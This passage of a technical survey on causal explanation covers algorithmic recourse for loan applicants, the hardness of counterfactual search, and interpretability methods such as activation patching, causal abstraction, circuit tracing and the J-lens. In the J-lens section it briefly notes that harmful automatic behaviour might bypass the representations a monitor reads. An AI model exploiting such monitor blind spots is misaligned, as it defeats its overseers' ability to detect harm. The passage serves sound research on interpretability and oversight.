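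The search must also account for what kind of action each feature allows. People can't change their race, and they can change their credit score only through other things, such as salary and savings. They can change a balance directly, but the result depends on the kind of intervention. Suppose the applicant gets a raise of $5,000 and a gift of $2,500 from her family, and goes on saving as before. Her balance becomes 24,000 + 2,500 + 2,500 = 29,000, and her total is exactly 225,000. The ordinary do-operator would instead fix her balance at $27,500 and cut its link to her salary, which would give a total of 217,500 and another refusal. Karimi and colleagues therefore add a second kind of intervention, which shifts a variable and leaves its causes in place.

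All of this concerns the bank's decision. A change that leads the bank to approve an applicant may not make the applicant more likely to repay, because a model can score applicants higher for a feature that has no effect on repayment.

### Recourse when the equations are unknown

The calculation used an exact equation for savings, but no bank has such an equation. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that this problem remains however much data the bank collects. Nobody can in general guarantee recourse without the true structural equations, unless the features a person changes have no effects on other features.

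The proof uses two causal models that share a hidden number, equally likely to be anything from 0 to K. Under certain conditions, a feature X3 equals the hidden number in model A and K minus the hidden number in model B. Both rules make every value from 0 to K equally likely, so the two models predict the same observations and the same results for all experiments. But for one person, the recorded features imply that the hidden number is 0. If this person changed another feature, X1, model A predicts that X3 would be 0 and model B predicts that it would be K. If approval depends on a high X3, advice to change X1 would work in model B but fail in model A. Counterfactual Shapley values have the same problem. Even knowing the true equations may not be enough to determine a person's counterfactual outcome, because their records do not always determine the background factors.

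The paper offers two methods for finding advice that will probably work when success cannot be guaranteed. Both require the causal graph and assume that there are no hidden common causes. The first also assumes that the background factors add normally distributed noise. It weights many possible equations by how well they fit the data, and recommends an action only if the model's expected output exceeds the approval threshold by a safety margin. The second makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on people who share the features that the action would leave unchanged.

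The researchers tested both methods on simulated loan applicants with seven features, using equations they had written themselves. They compared the two with methods that estimate a single set of equations and treat it as true. The table shows the percentage of recommendations that led to approval under the true equations for three types of bank model, and the average cost of the recommendations for the first type.

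| Method | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest | Cost (logistic regression) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15.8 |
| Single linear estimate | 19 | 80 | 94 | 15.4 |
| Single non-linear estimate | 41 | 87 | 92 | 15.6 |
| Many possible equations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 18.0 |
| Average over similar people | 94 | 95 | 100 | 23.7 |

The action that takes the least effort stops right at the approval threshold, so a small error in the equations can leave the applicant just short. The safety margin prevents most of these failures but requires more effort from applicants. However, every method in the test had the correct causal graph, so the test didn't measure what happens when an analyst draws an arrow in the wrong direction.

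The choice between the two methods also depends on what the background factors represent. If u is mostly the applicant's own thrift, it will probably be the same when she reapplies, and the calculation should use her value. If u also includes conditions that may change before then, such as the state of the economy, the average over similar people is the better guide.

### How hard the search is

Finding the nearest counterfactual can take too much computation, even without causal requirements. Artelt and colleagues collected the known results for different types of model. For a linear rule like the bank's, or a single decision tree, an algorithm can find the nearest counterfactual in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For neural networks with ReLU units and for combinations of several models, the problem is generally NP-complete or harder, so an efficient method would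 also solve a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. If the counterfactual must also be plausible, and plausibility is measured with a neural network, the problem is NP-complete even for a linear rule.

Artelt and colleagues prove that even finding a counterfactual close to the best one is intractable in the worst case. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a solution to the minimization problem within a factor of 2^p(n) of the optimum, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. The theorems cover three kinds of model with yes/no inputs: neural networks with one hidden layer, averages of decision trees, and nearest-neighbour models, which classify a case by the most similar stored cases.

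Such a generous factor makes no difference because the objective combines the loss and the cost. When λ is tiny, any change that reaches the wanted output scores close to zero and any change that misses it scores far higher. Even a very rough approximation algorithm would therefore have to determine whether the wanted output is reachable. The proofs encode 3-SAT in this form, a standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions.

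These results describe worst cases, which the refused applicant will rarely meet. Any approved applicant in the bank's records provides a valid counterfactual, and the bank can check any other possible counterfactual by running the model once. But she may not be sure that a smaller change would have been too little. Artelt and colleagues suggest looking for a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of the best one, and they call for research on average cases. They also found no complexity results for causal counterfactuals, the kind she needs for recourse, and few for continuous features such as income.

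### What a counterfactual can guarantee

Other limits would remain however much computing power were available. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) list nine properties one might want from a method for generating counterfactuals and prove which can hold together.

Their running example is a classifier that selects where to take a friend. It selects the beach on hot days. It selects the mountains if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if the weather is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it selects the cinema.

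In Amgoud and Cooper's terms, a necessary reason consists of values that the case already has, and changing them to anything else changes the decision. On a hot day, "if it had not been hot, the choice would have been different" gives a necessary reason, because either of the other two temperatures would have changed the choice. A sufficient reason consists of new values that would change the decision, as in "if it had been mild, the choice would have been different".

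On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the classifier chooses the cinema. Changing the weather to hot or the friend's taste to skiing would change the choice, but changing the weather to mild or the taste to climbing would not. Changing both features can also leave the choice unchanged, as on a mild day with a friend who likes skiing. This case therefore has no necessary reason, so no method can give a necessary reason for every case.

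Amgoud and Cooper prove that each of seven sets of properties is incompatible. Some of these conflicts follow directly from the definitions. For example, a non-empty explanation cannot consist only of values the case has and also only of values it lacks. A more informative conflict involves Strong Validity, which requires new values that change the decision whatever the other features are. Suppose a model computes the exclusive-or of two yes/no features, and both are "no". Changing either one changes the output, but changing both changes it back, so no new value guarantees a different output.

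The combinations that remain possible define five types of counterfactual, and nearly all existing methods produce only one of them. That type guarantees Weak Validity, which means that the new values change the decision as long as every other feature stays the same. This condition fails when a raise also changes the applicant's savings. A strongly valid explanation would hold despite such side effects. In the loan example, a balance of $45,000 is enough at any salary, even if the applicant loses her job, because 5 × 45,000 = 225,000. But that balance is much harder to reach than $30,000, and for some models no strongly valid explanation exists.

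Amgoud and Cooper expect people to prefer necessary reasons where they exist, because one short statement covers every alternative. Only experiments with users can test this prediction.

### Karimi's two theorems

Recourse requires a causal model of the world. Karimi's 2026 position paper claims that all of explainable AI requires one, and supports this with two theorems.

He sorts the questions people ask about AI into three pairs. The first pair covers what explains the data's distribution and which underlying factors generate the data. The second covers how the model turns inputs into outputs and how its internal mechanisms work. The third covers why the model made a decision and why that decision would differ for a different input. An answer is "accurate and complete" if it exactly matches what the true structural causal model predicts.

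The sufficiency theorem states that someone with full access to the true causal model can answer all six questions accurately and completely, given standard assumptions such as no unmeasured common causes. This follows almost directly from how correctness is defined. The necessity theorem states that someone using a causal model that differs from the true one, even in a single equation or in the distribution of the background factors, will answer at least one of the six questions incorrectly.

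The necessity theorem depends on an assumption that Karimi states just before it, that any two different causal models in the class under consideration give different answers to at least one of the six questions. The whole proof is that any model other than the true one must then differ from it on some question, and its answer to that question is wrong because the true model's answer is correct by definition. The theorem adds only this definition of a correct answer to the assumption.

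So the issue is whether the assumption is true. Karimi defends it for models that fit the same observations but differ in the direction of an arrow, because an intervention or a counterfactual question will distinguish them. The two models with the hidden number also support him, since a counterfactual question distinguishes them even though no experiment can.

But some models differ and still make the same predictions, including counterfactual ones. Suppose one analyst writes balance = 0.3 × salary + u, with u in dollars, and another writes balance = 0.3 × salary + 1,000 × u, with u in thousands of dollars. Their equations and their distributions for u differ, but the analysts agree on every balance, on the effect of every raise, and on what would have happened to every applicant. Only a question about the background factor u can distinguish the two models. Karimi's definition of a correct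 answer requires the underlying factors to match, so the assumption holds, but one of the six questions then becomes in effect a request for the causal model.

The theorem also implies much less about any single question, because a model with an error in it may still answer that question correctly. To advise the loan applicant, an analyst needs to know how her salary affects her balance, but not what determines her salary. To answer questions about the bank's formula, the analyst can run it. The hidden common causes in Karimi's proof complicate questions about outcomes such as repayment, but not about the formula.

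The sufficiency theorem has a different weakness. Engineers who have a neural network's weights already have its complete and exact causal model, yet nobody regards the network as explained. Karimi accepts that people cannot comprehend billions of low-level variables, and that even a perfect causal model of pixels would be unhelpful until someone translated it into concepts people use. His theorems therefore define when an answer is correct, but not when it is an explanation a person could follow.

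### An ideal that data cannot always check

Karimi anticipates the objection that his theorems are tautologies and replies that they set an ideal rather than describe a procedure. He compares this ideal to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best classifier theoretically possible for a given problem, which researchers almost never have but try to approximate. He argues that explanations should likewise approximate the true causal model, and that it is better to tackle causal discovery openly than to keep inventing methods that nobody can evaluate.

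The comparison works well for questions about interventions, where an experiment can show which of two explanations is closer to the truth. Researchers can also rank two classifiers on fresh data without knowing the optimal one. The comparison works less well for counterfactuals about the world, because no data can rank the two hidden-number models, even though they imply different advice for the same person.

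The main practical objection is that causal methods cannot fix explainable AI if their assumptions rarely hold. Karimi acknowledges that discovery algorithms typically assume that there are no hidden common causes and that independence in the data reflects the causal structure. The algorithms also need large samples, and even then several causal graphs often fit the data, as with the two normal features.

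Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, are more pessimistic about reform and think that further attempts to repair the field may only add to its confusion. Karimi is one of the paper's many co-authors. They say many causal explanations will be incomplete or unsuccessful and will have to rely on practical testing. They also pose a dilemma for post-hoc explanations. If a second model used to explain the original matched it completely, the original would not be a black box and would need no explanation. Otherwise, the second model is unfaithful, or nobody knows whether it is faithful. They would rather have qualified experts check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and have researchers develop models that people can interpret directly.

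The dilemma is a serious problem for any simple model offered as a stand-in for a whole complex model, but it does not apply to a narrower claim such as "With a balance of $30,000 and the same salary, the bank would have approved the loan." That claim describes almost nothing of how the bank's model works, but it is exactly true of the model, and running the model once with those values confirms it. Verification also cannot replace recourse, because proof that the bank's predictions are accurate would not tell the applicant how to get a loan.

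Karimi concedes that explanations based on correlation, such as feature scores and heatmaps, may be enough when the goal is to detect patterns, biases or anomalies and nobody intends to intervene. One example is the heatmap that exposed the copyright watermark on the horse pictures. This concession is compatible with his necessity theorem, which concerns exact answers to all six questions at once, but it considerably weakens the claim that explainable AI is causality in disguise. It leaves a more modest and better supported claim, that people who want to act on an explanation need causal knowledge about whatever their action will affect.

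He argues that even a partial causal model is useful to them. When circumstances change, usually only one causal mechanism changes. If higher interest rates led people to save more, the analyst would have to update the savings equation, but the bank's formula and the other equations would still hold. A correlation between salary and approval depends on all of these mechanisms, so the analyst would have to estimate it again.

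### Discovering concepts and relations

Karimi proposes two research directions, and the first is to discover the concepts that explanations should use. In the loan example, the variables are salary and balance, which already mean something to the applicant, unlike the pixels in a heatmap. Other methods, such as TCAV, measure how much a concept chosen by the user, like "striped", matters to an image classifier. TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of, so it would miss a watermark that nobody suspected. Karimi wants methods that find concepts automatically, at a level of detail that suits the user. For a neural network, researchers would also have to show that the concepts have the same causal relations as the units they summarize, which is the subject of work on causal abstraction.

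Karimi's other direction is to discover how the variables affect each other. Existing algorithms become very slow with many variables, so he suggests faster approximations, methods that learn the concepts and their relations together, and systems that let users correct the causal model as they go. He also asks how errors in a discovered causal model affect the explanations built on it.

Recourse is a good setting for studying that last question, because the analyst needs only the equations for what a person's actions would affect, and may not need them exactly. Suppose the analyst knows only that the loan applicant would save between 20 and 40 per cent of any raise. At a savings rate s, she needs a raise of $25,000 / (1 + 5s), which is $12,500 at 20 per cent and about $8,300 at 40 per cent. A raise of $12,500 is therefore enough anywhere in the range. If the analyst knows only that a raise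 would not reduce her balance, the original figure of $100,000 is still safe advice, though it is more than she needs. In both cases, the analyst is assuming something about one particular person that data about other people can make plausible but cannot prove.

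## Intervention experiments inside neural networks

Finding out how much of a raise the loan applicant would save requires giving her one. This difficulty mostly disappears inside a neural network, because an engineer can read and set every internal value and rerun the same case as often as she likes. The structural equations are the network's own operations, and Karimi treats the input and any randomness in the computation as the background factors. Abduction, which often fails for people, is easy here because the engineer supplied the input.

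The field of mechanistic interpretability uses intervention experiments to describe how a network produces its behaviour. Karimi calls it a prime example of exact causal discovery. The hard part is finding a description that is causally correct and short enough to understand.

### Activation patching

An activation is the value a unit or group of units takes while the network processes an input. In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run into another and measure what changes.

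Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task in which a language model has to work out who receives something. One prompt is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the right continuation is Juana. For patching we need a second prompt, which can be the same text with Juana as the giver, so that the right continuation is Kristi. The measure is the model's score for "Juana" minus its score for "Kristi". Suppose it is 4 on the first prompt and −4 on the second. The experiment then has three steps:

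1. Run the model on the second prompt and save the activation at one place, such as the output of the tenth layer at the last word.
2. Run the model on the first prompt, and overwrite the activation at that place with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers finish, and measure the difference in scores again.

If the difference is now −2, the swap has moved the output by 6 of the 8 points that separate the two prompts. Nothing else was replaced, so the swap caused the shift. If the difference is still 4, replacing this one activation had no effect. Repeating the experiment for every layer and word shows where information about the giver affects the answer. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) connects the method to causal mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues used in 2020 to trace gender bias through the layers of a language model.

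These results are causal, but the experiment can only detect information that differs between the two prompts. An effect of zero doesn't prove that the swapped part lacks the information, because another part may carry the same information and be enough on its own. A large effect shows where the information is, but not what the network does with it.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers propose a simple algorithm to describe what the network does, then test whether the network implements it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* (2023) provides the theory for these tests. Under this theory, an algorithm explains a network if corresponding interventions on the algorithm and the network give corresponding results. The usual intervention is an interchange intervention, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as swapping the representation of one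 input into the model while it processes another. Activation patching is one way to do this.

A network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, might compute S = x + y first and then add z, or compute T = y + z first and then add x. Both algorithms give the right sum for every input, so we cannot tell from inputs and outputs alone which one the network uses.

Suppose a researcher thinks that certain neurons hold S. She runs the network on (4, 5, 8), copies the values of those neurons into a run on (1, 2, 3), and reads the output. The result depends on what the neurons hold:

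| What the copied neurons hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the later layers use | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| x + y | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| y + z | 1 + 13 = 14 |
| The whole sum | 17 |

An output of 12 supports her hypothesis, but a single match can be a coincidence. If she had copied from (4, 5, 6) instead, both algorithms would have predicted 12. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

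The variable may also be spread over several neurons. Suppose two neurons hold

a = 0.6S + 0.8z and b = 0.8S − 0.6z,

and the next layer computes the output as 1.4a + 0.2b, which equals S + z. Swapping only the first neuron gives 16.64, and swapping only the second gives 6.36. Neither is 12, although the network does use S. The researcher first has to convert a and b into S and z, using S = 0.6a + 0.8b and z = 0.8a − 0.6b. If she then replaces S and converts back, the output is exactly 12.

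This conversion is called an alignment map. In distributed alignment search, researchers fix how many of the new coordinates stand for each variable, then use gradient descent to adjust the map until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. The original method allows only linear maps like the one in the example. Its users assume that networks encode concepts linearly, and much of the later dispute concerns what happens without that assumption.

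### Circuit tracing

Unlike distributed alignment search, which requires a candidate algorithm, circuit tracing produces a diagram of the computation a model performs on a particular prompt. Anthropic introduced the method in 2025 in *Circuit Tracing* and applied it to simple behaviours of an 18-layer language model. Single neurons are poorly suited to such a diagram because many respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore built a replacement model that replaces the original's multi-layer perceptrons, which process each position in the text separately, with more interpretable components called cross-layer transcoders. They trained the transcoders to approximate the perceptrons' output using features, only a few of which are active at a time.

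The resulting diagram is an attribution graph. According to the documentation of *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation, the graph's nodes are the active features, the input tokens (words or pieces of words), the output scores and error nodes. The error nodes stand for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. Each arrow shows the direct effect of one node on another. The method keeps the model's attention patterns fixed, so the effects on a node add up. If a feature's total input is 5 and an error node supplies 2 of it, the graph leaves 40 per cent of that input unexplained.

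The errors can be large. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a third-party summary of the work, reports that the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. This figure does not measure how often the graphs are correct, because the replacement may match the original's token for the wrong reasons, and a graph may be partly right even when the tokens differ. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) claims only that the graphs partially reveal the steps behind an output.

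Afroogh and colleagues' dilemma about explaining one model with another applies here, since the graph describes the replacement model. But researchers can test what it implies about the original model. If the graph shows that a feature led to the answer, they can set that feature to zero or another value and check whether the original model's output changes as the graph predicts. A successful test supports only the arrow or path tested.

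### Several explanations for one network

Even a perfect result on such tests may not identify a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute the exclusive-or of two yes/no inputs. It had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possibility.

They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour when everything else is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. On average, logic gates could be assigned to each circuit's neurons in about 536 ways, giving 45,543 explanations in total. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be implemented. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

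These explanations can contradict each other about what the network computes. One way to compute an exclusive-or is to check that at least one of the two inputs is "yes" and that they aren't both "yes". Another is to check whether only the first is "yes" or only the second is. The two methods always give the same answer but share no intermediate steps.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid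 circuits.

The totals overstate some of these conflicts. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network could contain two working copies of it. An exclusive-or has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), which leaves few chances to rule out an explanation. A language model receives far more varied inputs, but it also contains far more candidate circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models might not have the problem, but argue that anyone who believes this has to show why.

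Some evidence suggests that larger models have a related problem. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reviews work in which researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined a behaviour and obtained markedly different circuits from the same transformer. An explanation that depends this much on wording may describe the examples as much as the model.

### When any algorithm fits

Sutter and colleagues raise a more basic objection: the alignment map itself can perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. They prove that if the map can be as complicated as necessary, any algorithm that solves a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that solves it. This holds for every value that some input could have produced in the network, so testing more swaps of this kind would not help show which algorithm the network uses.

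The proof makes four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- Some setting of each layer can produce each output.
- The network has enough neurons in the right order to match the steps of the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for language models, though some can fail.

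The addition network shows roughly how this can happen. Suppose the network computes y + z first. Its activations still distinguish every input, so a complicated enough map can recover x, y and z from them, add x and y, and output the result as the coordinate S. When the researcher sets S to 9, the map converts the new coordinates back into whatever activations make the later layers output 12. The swap passes the test even though the map, rather than the network, computed x + y.

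Trained maps can behave like this in practice. For the task with Juana and Kristi, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that first determines the order of the names in the sentence. They tried to align it with small language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect even for untrained models with random weights. In the largest model, performance on the task began to improve only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map had near-perfect accuracy from the start.

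### Replies to the objections

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, to which the theorem does not apply. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance during training, as one would hope if the maps were finding something the model had learned. But good evidence suggests that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and linear maps would miss those. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

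Another reply is that a map should work on inputs it was not trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names and tested on another, accuracy was low, so the perfect scores depended on the particular names. This check is useful and easy to add, but it is not sufficient, because in their other experiments the maps did generalize to new test data.

A third group of researchers denies that an explanation has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that swaps can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the network works. Wu and colleagues replied that explanations from distributed alignment search still let people predict and control the network. This defence is good for an engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour, but weaker for someone who wants to know why the model gave an answer. Two explanations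 can make the same predictions for every swap tried so far and different predictions for the next, as the two addition algorithms do when the source changes from (4, 5, 6) to (4, 5, 8).

Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues question rejecting an explanation just because a completely different one uses one fewer node. They prefer stricter causal requirements that would also require researchers to show that the parts they leave out make no difference.

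### Interventions on unspoken words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method that avoids some of these problems. It finds concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it does.

At each position in the text, a language model maintains a vector that every layer reads and updates. The J-lens measures how a small change to this vector in one layer would affect the final layer, at that position and all later ones. For layer ℓ, it computes

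J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ],

where h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average is over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying the result by the matrix that the model uses to turn final vectors into word scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. To swap "spider" for "ant", the researchers measure how strongly the activation points in each of the two directions, exchange the two values, and leave the rest of the activation alone.

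The method is linear and is not trained to make swaps succeed. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) explains that the directions come from the model's own derivatives. A successful swap is therefore harder to dismiss as an artifact of the map. The method could still be circular, because it selects directions by their effect on the model's output. If swapping the direction for "eight" with the one for "six" changed the answer from eight to six, that would show very little.

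Gurnee and colleagues therefore swapped intermediate concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, a model asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has must identify a spider before it can answer 8. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered 6. On 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the swaps produced the expected new answer in 54 per cent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "eight", so the researchers also compared the layers at which the swaps took effect. Swaps of the intermediate concept worked about 17 per cent earlier than swaps of the answer, which is expected if the model uses the concept to compute the answer.

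They also tested whether these directions matter more than the rest of the activation. They built a representation of each intermediate concept without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept. They then split each representation into a part made up of a few J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. The table shows how often swapping each part produced the expected answer on 90 prompts.

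| What the researchers swapped | Expected answer (%) |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two words | 60 |
| The J-lens part of the averaged representation | 61 |
| The remainder | 28 |
| The remainder, with the J-lens part held at its original value | 6 |

The last row reports the kind of test that Méloux and colleagues ask for, which checks how much the omitted part can do by itself. The omitted part could do very little on these prompts, so the J-lens part accounted for most of the causal effect despite its small size.

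Another experiment shows why reading concepts from a model is not enough to explain its output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text never named. With a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was among the strongest J-lens words whatever the task. When the researchers swapped it for "French", the model changed its answer about which language the passage was in, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An explanation that listed "Spanish" as a reason for the output would be right for the first two tasks and wrong for the third, and the researchers could tell the difference only by intervening.

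Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position had a similarly selective effect. In the most extensive version, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to almost zero, while the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It did much better on mathematics problems when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, perhaps because it could read the intermediate results from its own text.

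Anthropic notes that most of a language model's work, including fluent speech and the recall of simple facts, does not involve these representations, so the method covers only part of what a model does. The basic J-lens can only name single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. It reveals little of interest in the first third of the layers, and the researchers cannot make sense of some of its readings. They do not consider it sufficient for monitoring a model, because a harmful behaviour that has become automatic might bypass these representations. Nearly all of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, but this is not enough to confirm the success rates.

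### Choosing one explanation and putting it into words

A good criterion for choosing between explanations would test rival explanations against each other. Méloux and colleagues point out that there is no systematic way to decide which algorithms to test, so researchers usually propose a few by hand. A program could instead generate many algorithms that fit the network's behaviour and look for the swaps on which their predictions differ most. For the two addition algorithms, it would choose (4, 5, 8) over (4, 5, 6).

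Such a competition is fair only if the alignment map cannot solve the task itself. To control for this, as the experiments on random networks suggest, researchers could train the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network and count only the trained network's improvement over the copy's score as evidence. Testing on new names would be a second control. Neither control would guarantee a unique explanation, but together they would exclude many that currently pass.

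The remaining explanation also has to make sense to people who don't study neural networks. The J-lens helps because it outputs words, but a list like "spider, legs, eight" does not show how the concepts are related. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that models combine concepts in ways that a plain list cannot capture. A swap can supply some of the missing structure by supporting a sentence such as "The model answered eight because it had identified a spider, and with an ant in its place it would have answered six." A user can understand that sentence, and anyone with access to the model's weights can check it. But the swaps failed in 30 per cent of trials even on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, so a system that wrote such explanations would need to run the swap for each answer before showing the sentence.

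## Tests of explanations against known answers

Swapping "spider" for "ant" tests only one explanation of one answer, and it requires access to the model's weights. To evaluate an explanation method as a whole, researchers set up cases where they know in advance what an output depends on, then check whether the method's explanations identify it.

Ordinary data rarely come with a known correct explanation. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that the correct explanation depends on the trained network, which may have learned a shortcut that no person would use. If a network recognizes a bird species by the trees behind it, an explanation that outlines the bird is wrong, even if it looks sensible.

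Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the correct label in the data from the features that influence the model's prediction, which may be irrelevant to the correct label. Researchers call both "ground truth", but a faithful explanation has to match the features that influence the prediction. Many tests establish only which features determine the label, then infer from the model's accuracy that it uses those features. This inference is sometimes wrong.

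### Randomizing the network

The earliest of these tests requires very little knowledge of the right answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what the classifier has learned, so a heatmap that explained the classifier should change. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorize the labels with over 95 per cent accuracy, but it does no better than guessing on new images. Its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

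Gradient heatmaps, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, passed both tests. So did Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed when the weights did, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no model. A sharp outline of a bird can therefore seem to explain the label "bird" even though it comes from the photograph.

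The bird stayed visible in Integrated Gradients heatmaps after several blocks of layers had been randomized, even though the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers changed. Someone looking only at the heatmaps would have missed that change.

If an explanation method fails these tests, that is a good reason not to use it for debugging a model, but passing them is much weaker evidence that the method works. A pattern of noise computed from the network's weights would also change whenever the weights did, but it would explain nothing.

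Researchers have since applied this check to other kinds of explanation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's activations into features that people or programs can label. In many settings, features from random networks got interpretability scores similar to those from trained ones. Sutter and colleagues found the same problem with non-linear alignment maps. Heap and colleagues also want comparisons with random networks to become routine.

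### Pictures with one relevant object

A stricter test needs a picture in which only one part can matter. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) used computer-generated scenes of three to ten coloured shapes on a plain grey surface, with questions such as what colour a particular cylinder is. The generator records where every object is, so the researchers know which pixels belong to the cylinder. Their network answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly.

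For simple questions that the network answered correctly, the table gives the average share of a heatmap's total score that fell on the object the question was about. For comparison, it also gives the average share that fell on any object.

| Method | On the right object (%) | On any object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) | 85 | 96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71 | 97 |
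| Guided Backpropagation | 58 | 72 |
| Gradient | 49 | 66 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 32 |

LRP, which Samek helped develop, ranked first. It passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among each unit's inputs in proportion to their contributions. Integrated Gradients almost never highlighted the background, but it assigned about a quarter of its total score to the wrong objects.

This ranking nearly reverses the results of the randomization tests, which Guided Backpropagation failed and Grad-CAM passed. Here Guided Backpropagation does fairly well and Grad-CAM comes last. About four fifths of the score that Guided Backpropagation put on objects went to the right one. An edge detector could not have produced this result, because it would give the same heatmap whatever the question was, so Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps do contain some information about what this network was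 doing. Grad-CAM did poorly partly because it enlarges a coarse map from a late layer, and its share rose to 29 per cent when the object was large. The reversal seems to have happened because the tests measure different properties. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, argue that this is true of the various faithfulness tests for heatmaps, so a method can pass some and fail others.

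The scores also make the methods look better than they are, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by trying them on the benchmark and keeping the best. Integrated Gradients needs a baseline image to represent "nothing there", and with the black image that its developers used, its share on the right object fell from 71 per cent to 27. A user with an ordinary photograph has no known answer to help choose a baseline.

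The design assumes that if only one feature in the data distinguishes the classes, and the model is accurate, then the model probably relies on that feature. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for building similar tests with time series, states this assumption explicitly. It is hard to doubt for questions about an object's colour, and Arras and colleagues got much the same scores when they used only those questions. In general it is less safe, because equally accurate models can work in different ways. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore argues that answers derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only when the researcher also builds the model by hand. Doing so removes the doubt, but it means testing explanations on models that nobody trained.

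### Removing parts and watching the output

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid the assumption by intervening. They build on FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic birds with detachable beaks, wings and other parts. To find out how much a part S matters to a model f on an image x, they generate the same bird without it and compute

g = f(x) − f(x without S).

Because the image is synthetic, removing a wing leaves no hole or smudge that could affect the model's output. The answer describes the model itself, so it holds even if the model is inaccurate. The researchers extended the idea from colour images to black-and-white images, time series and tables, and compared nine methods with the results. The table shows similarity scores (maximum 1) for five methods that either were tested on more than one type of data or had the best score.

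| Method | Images | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
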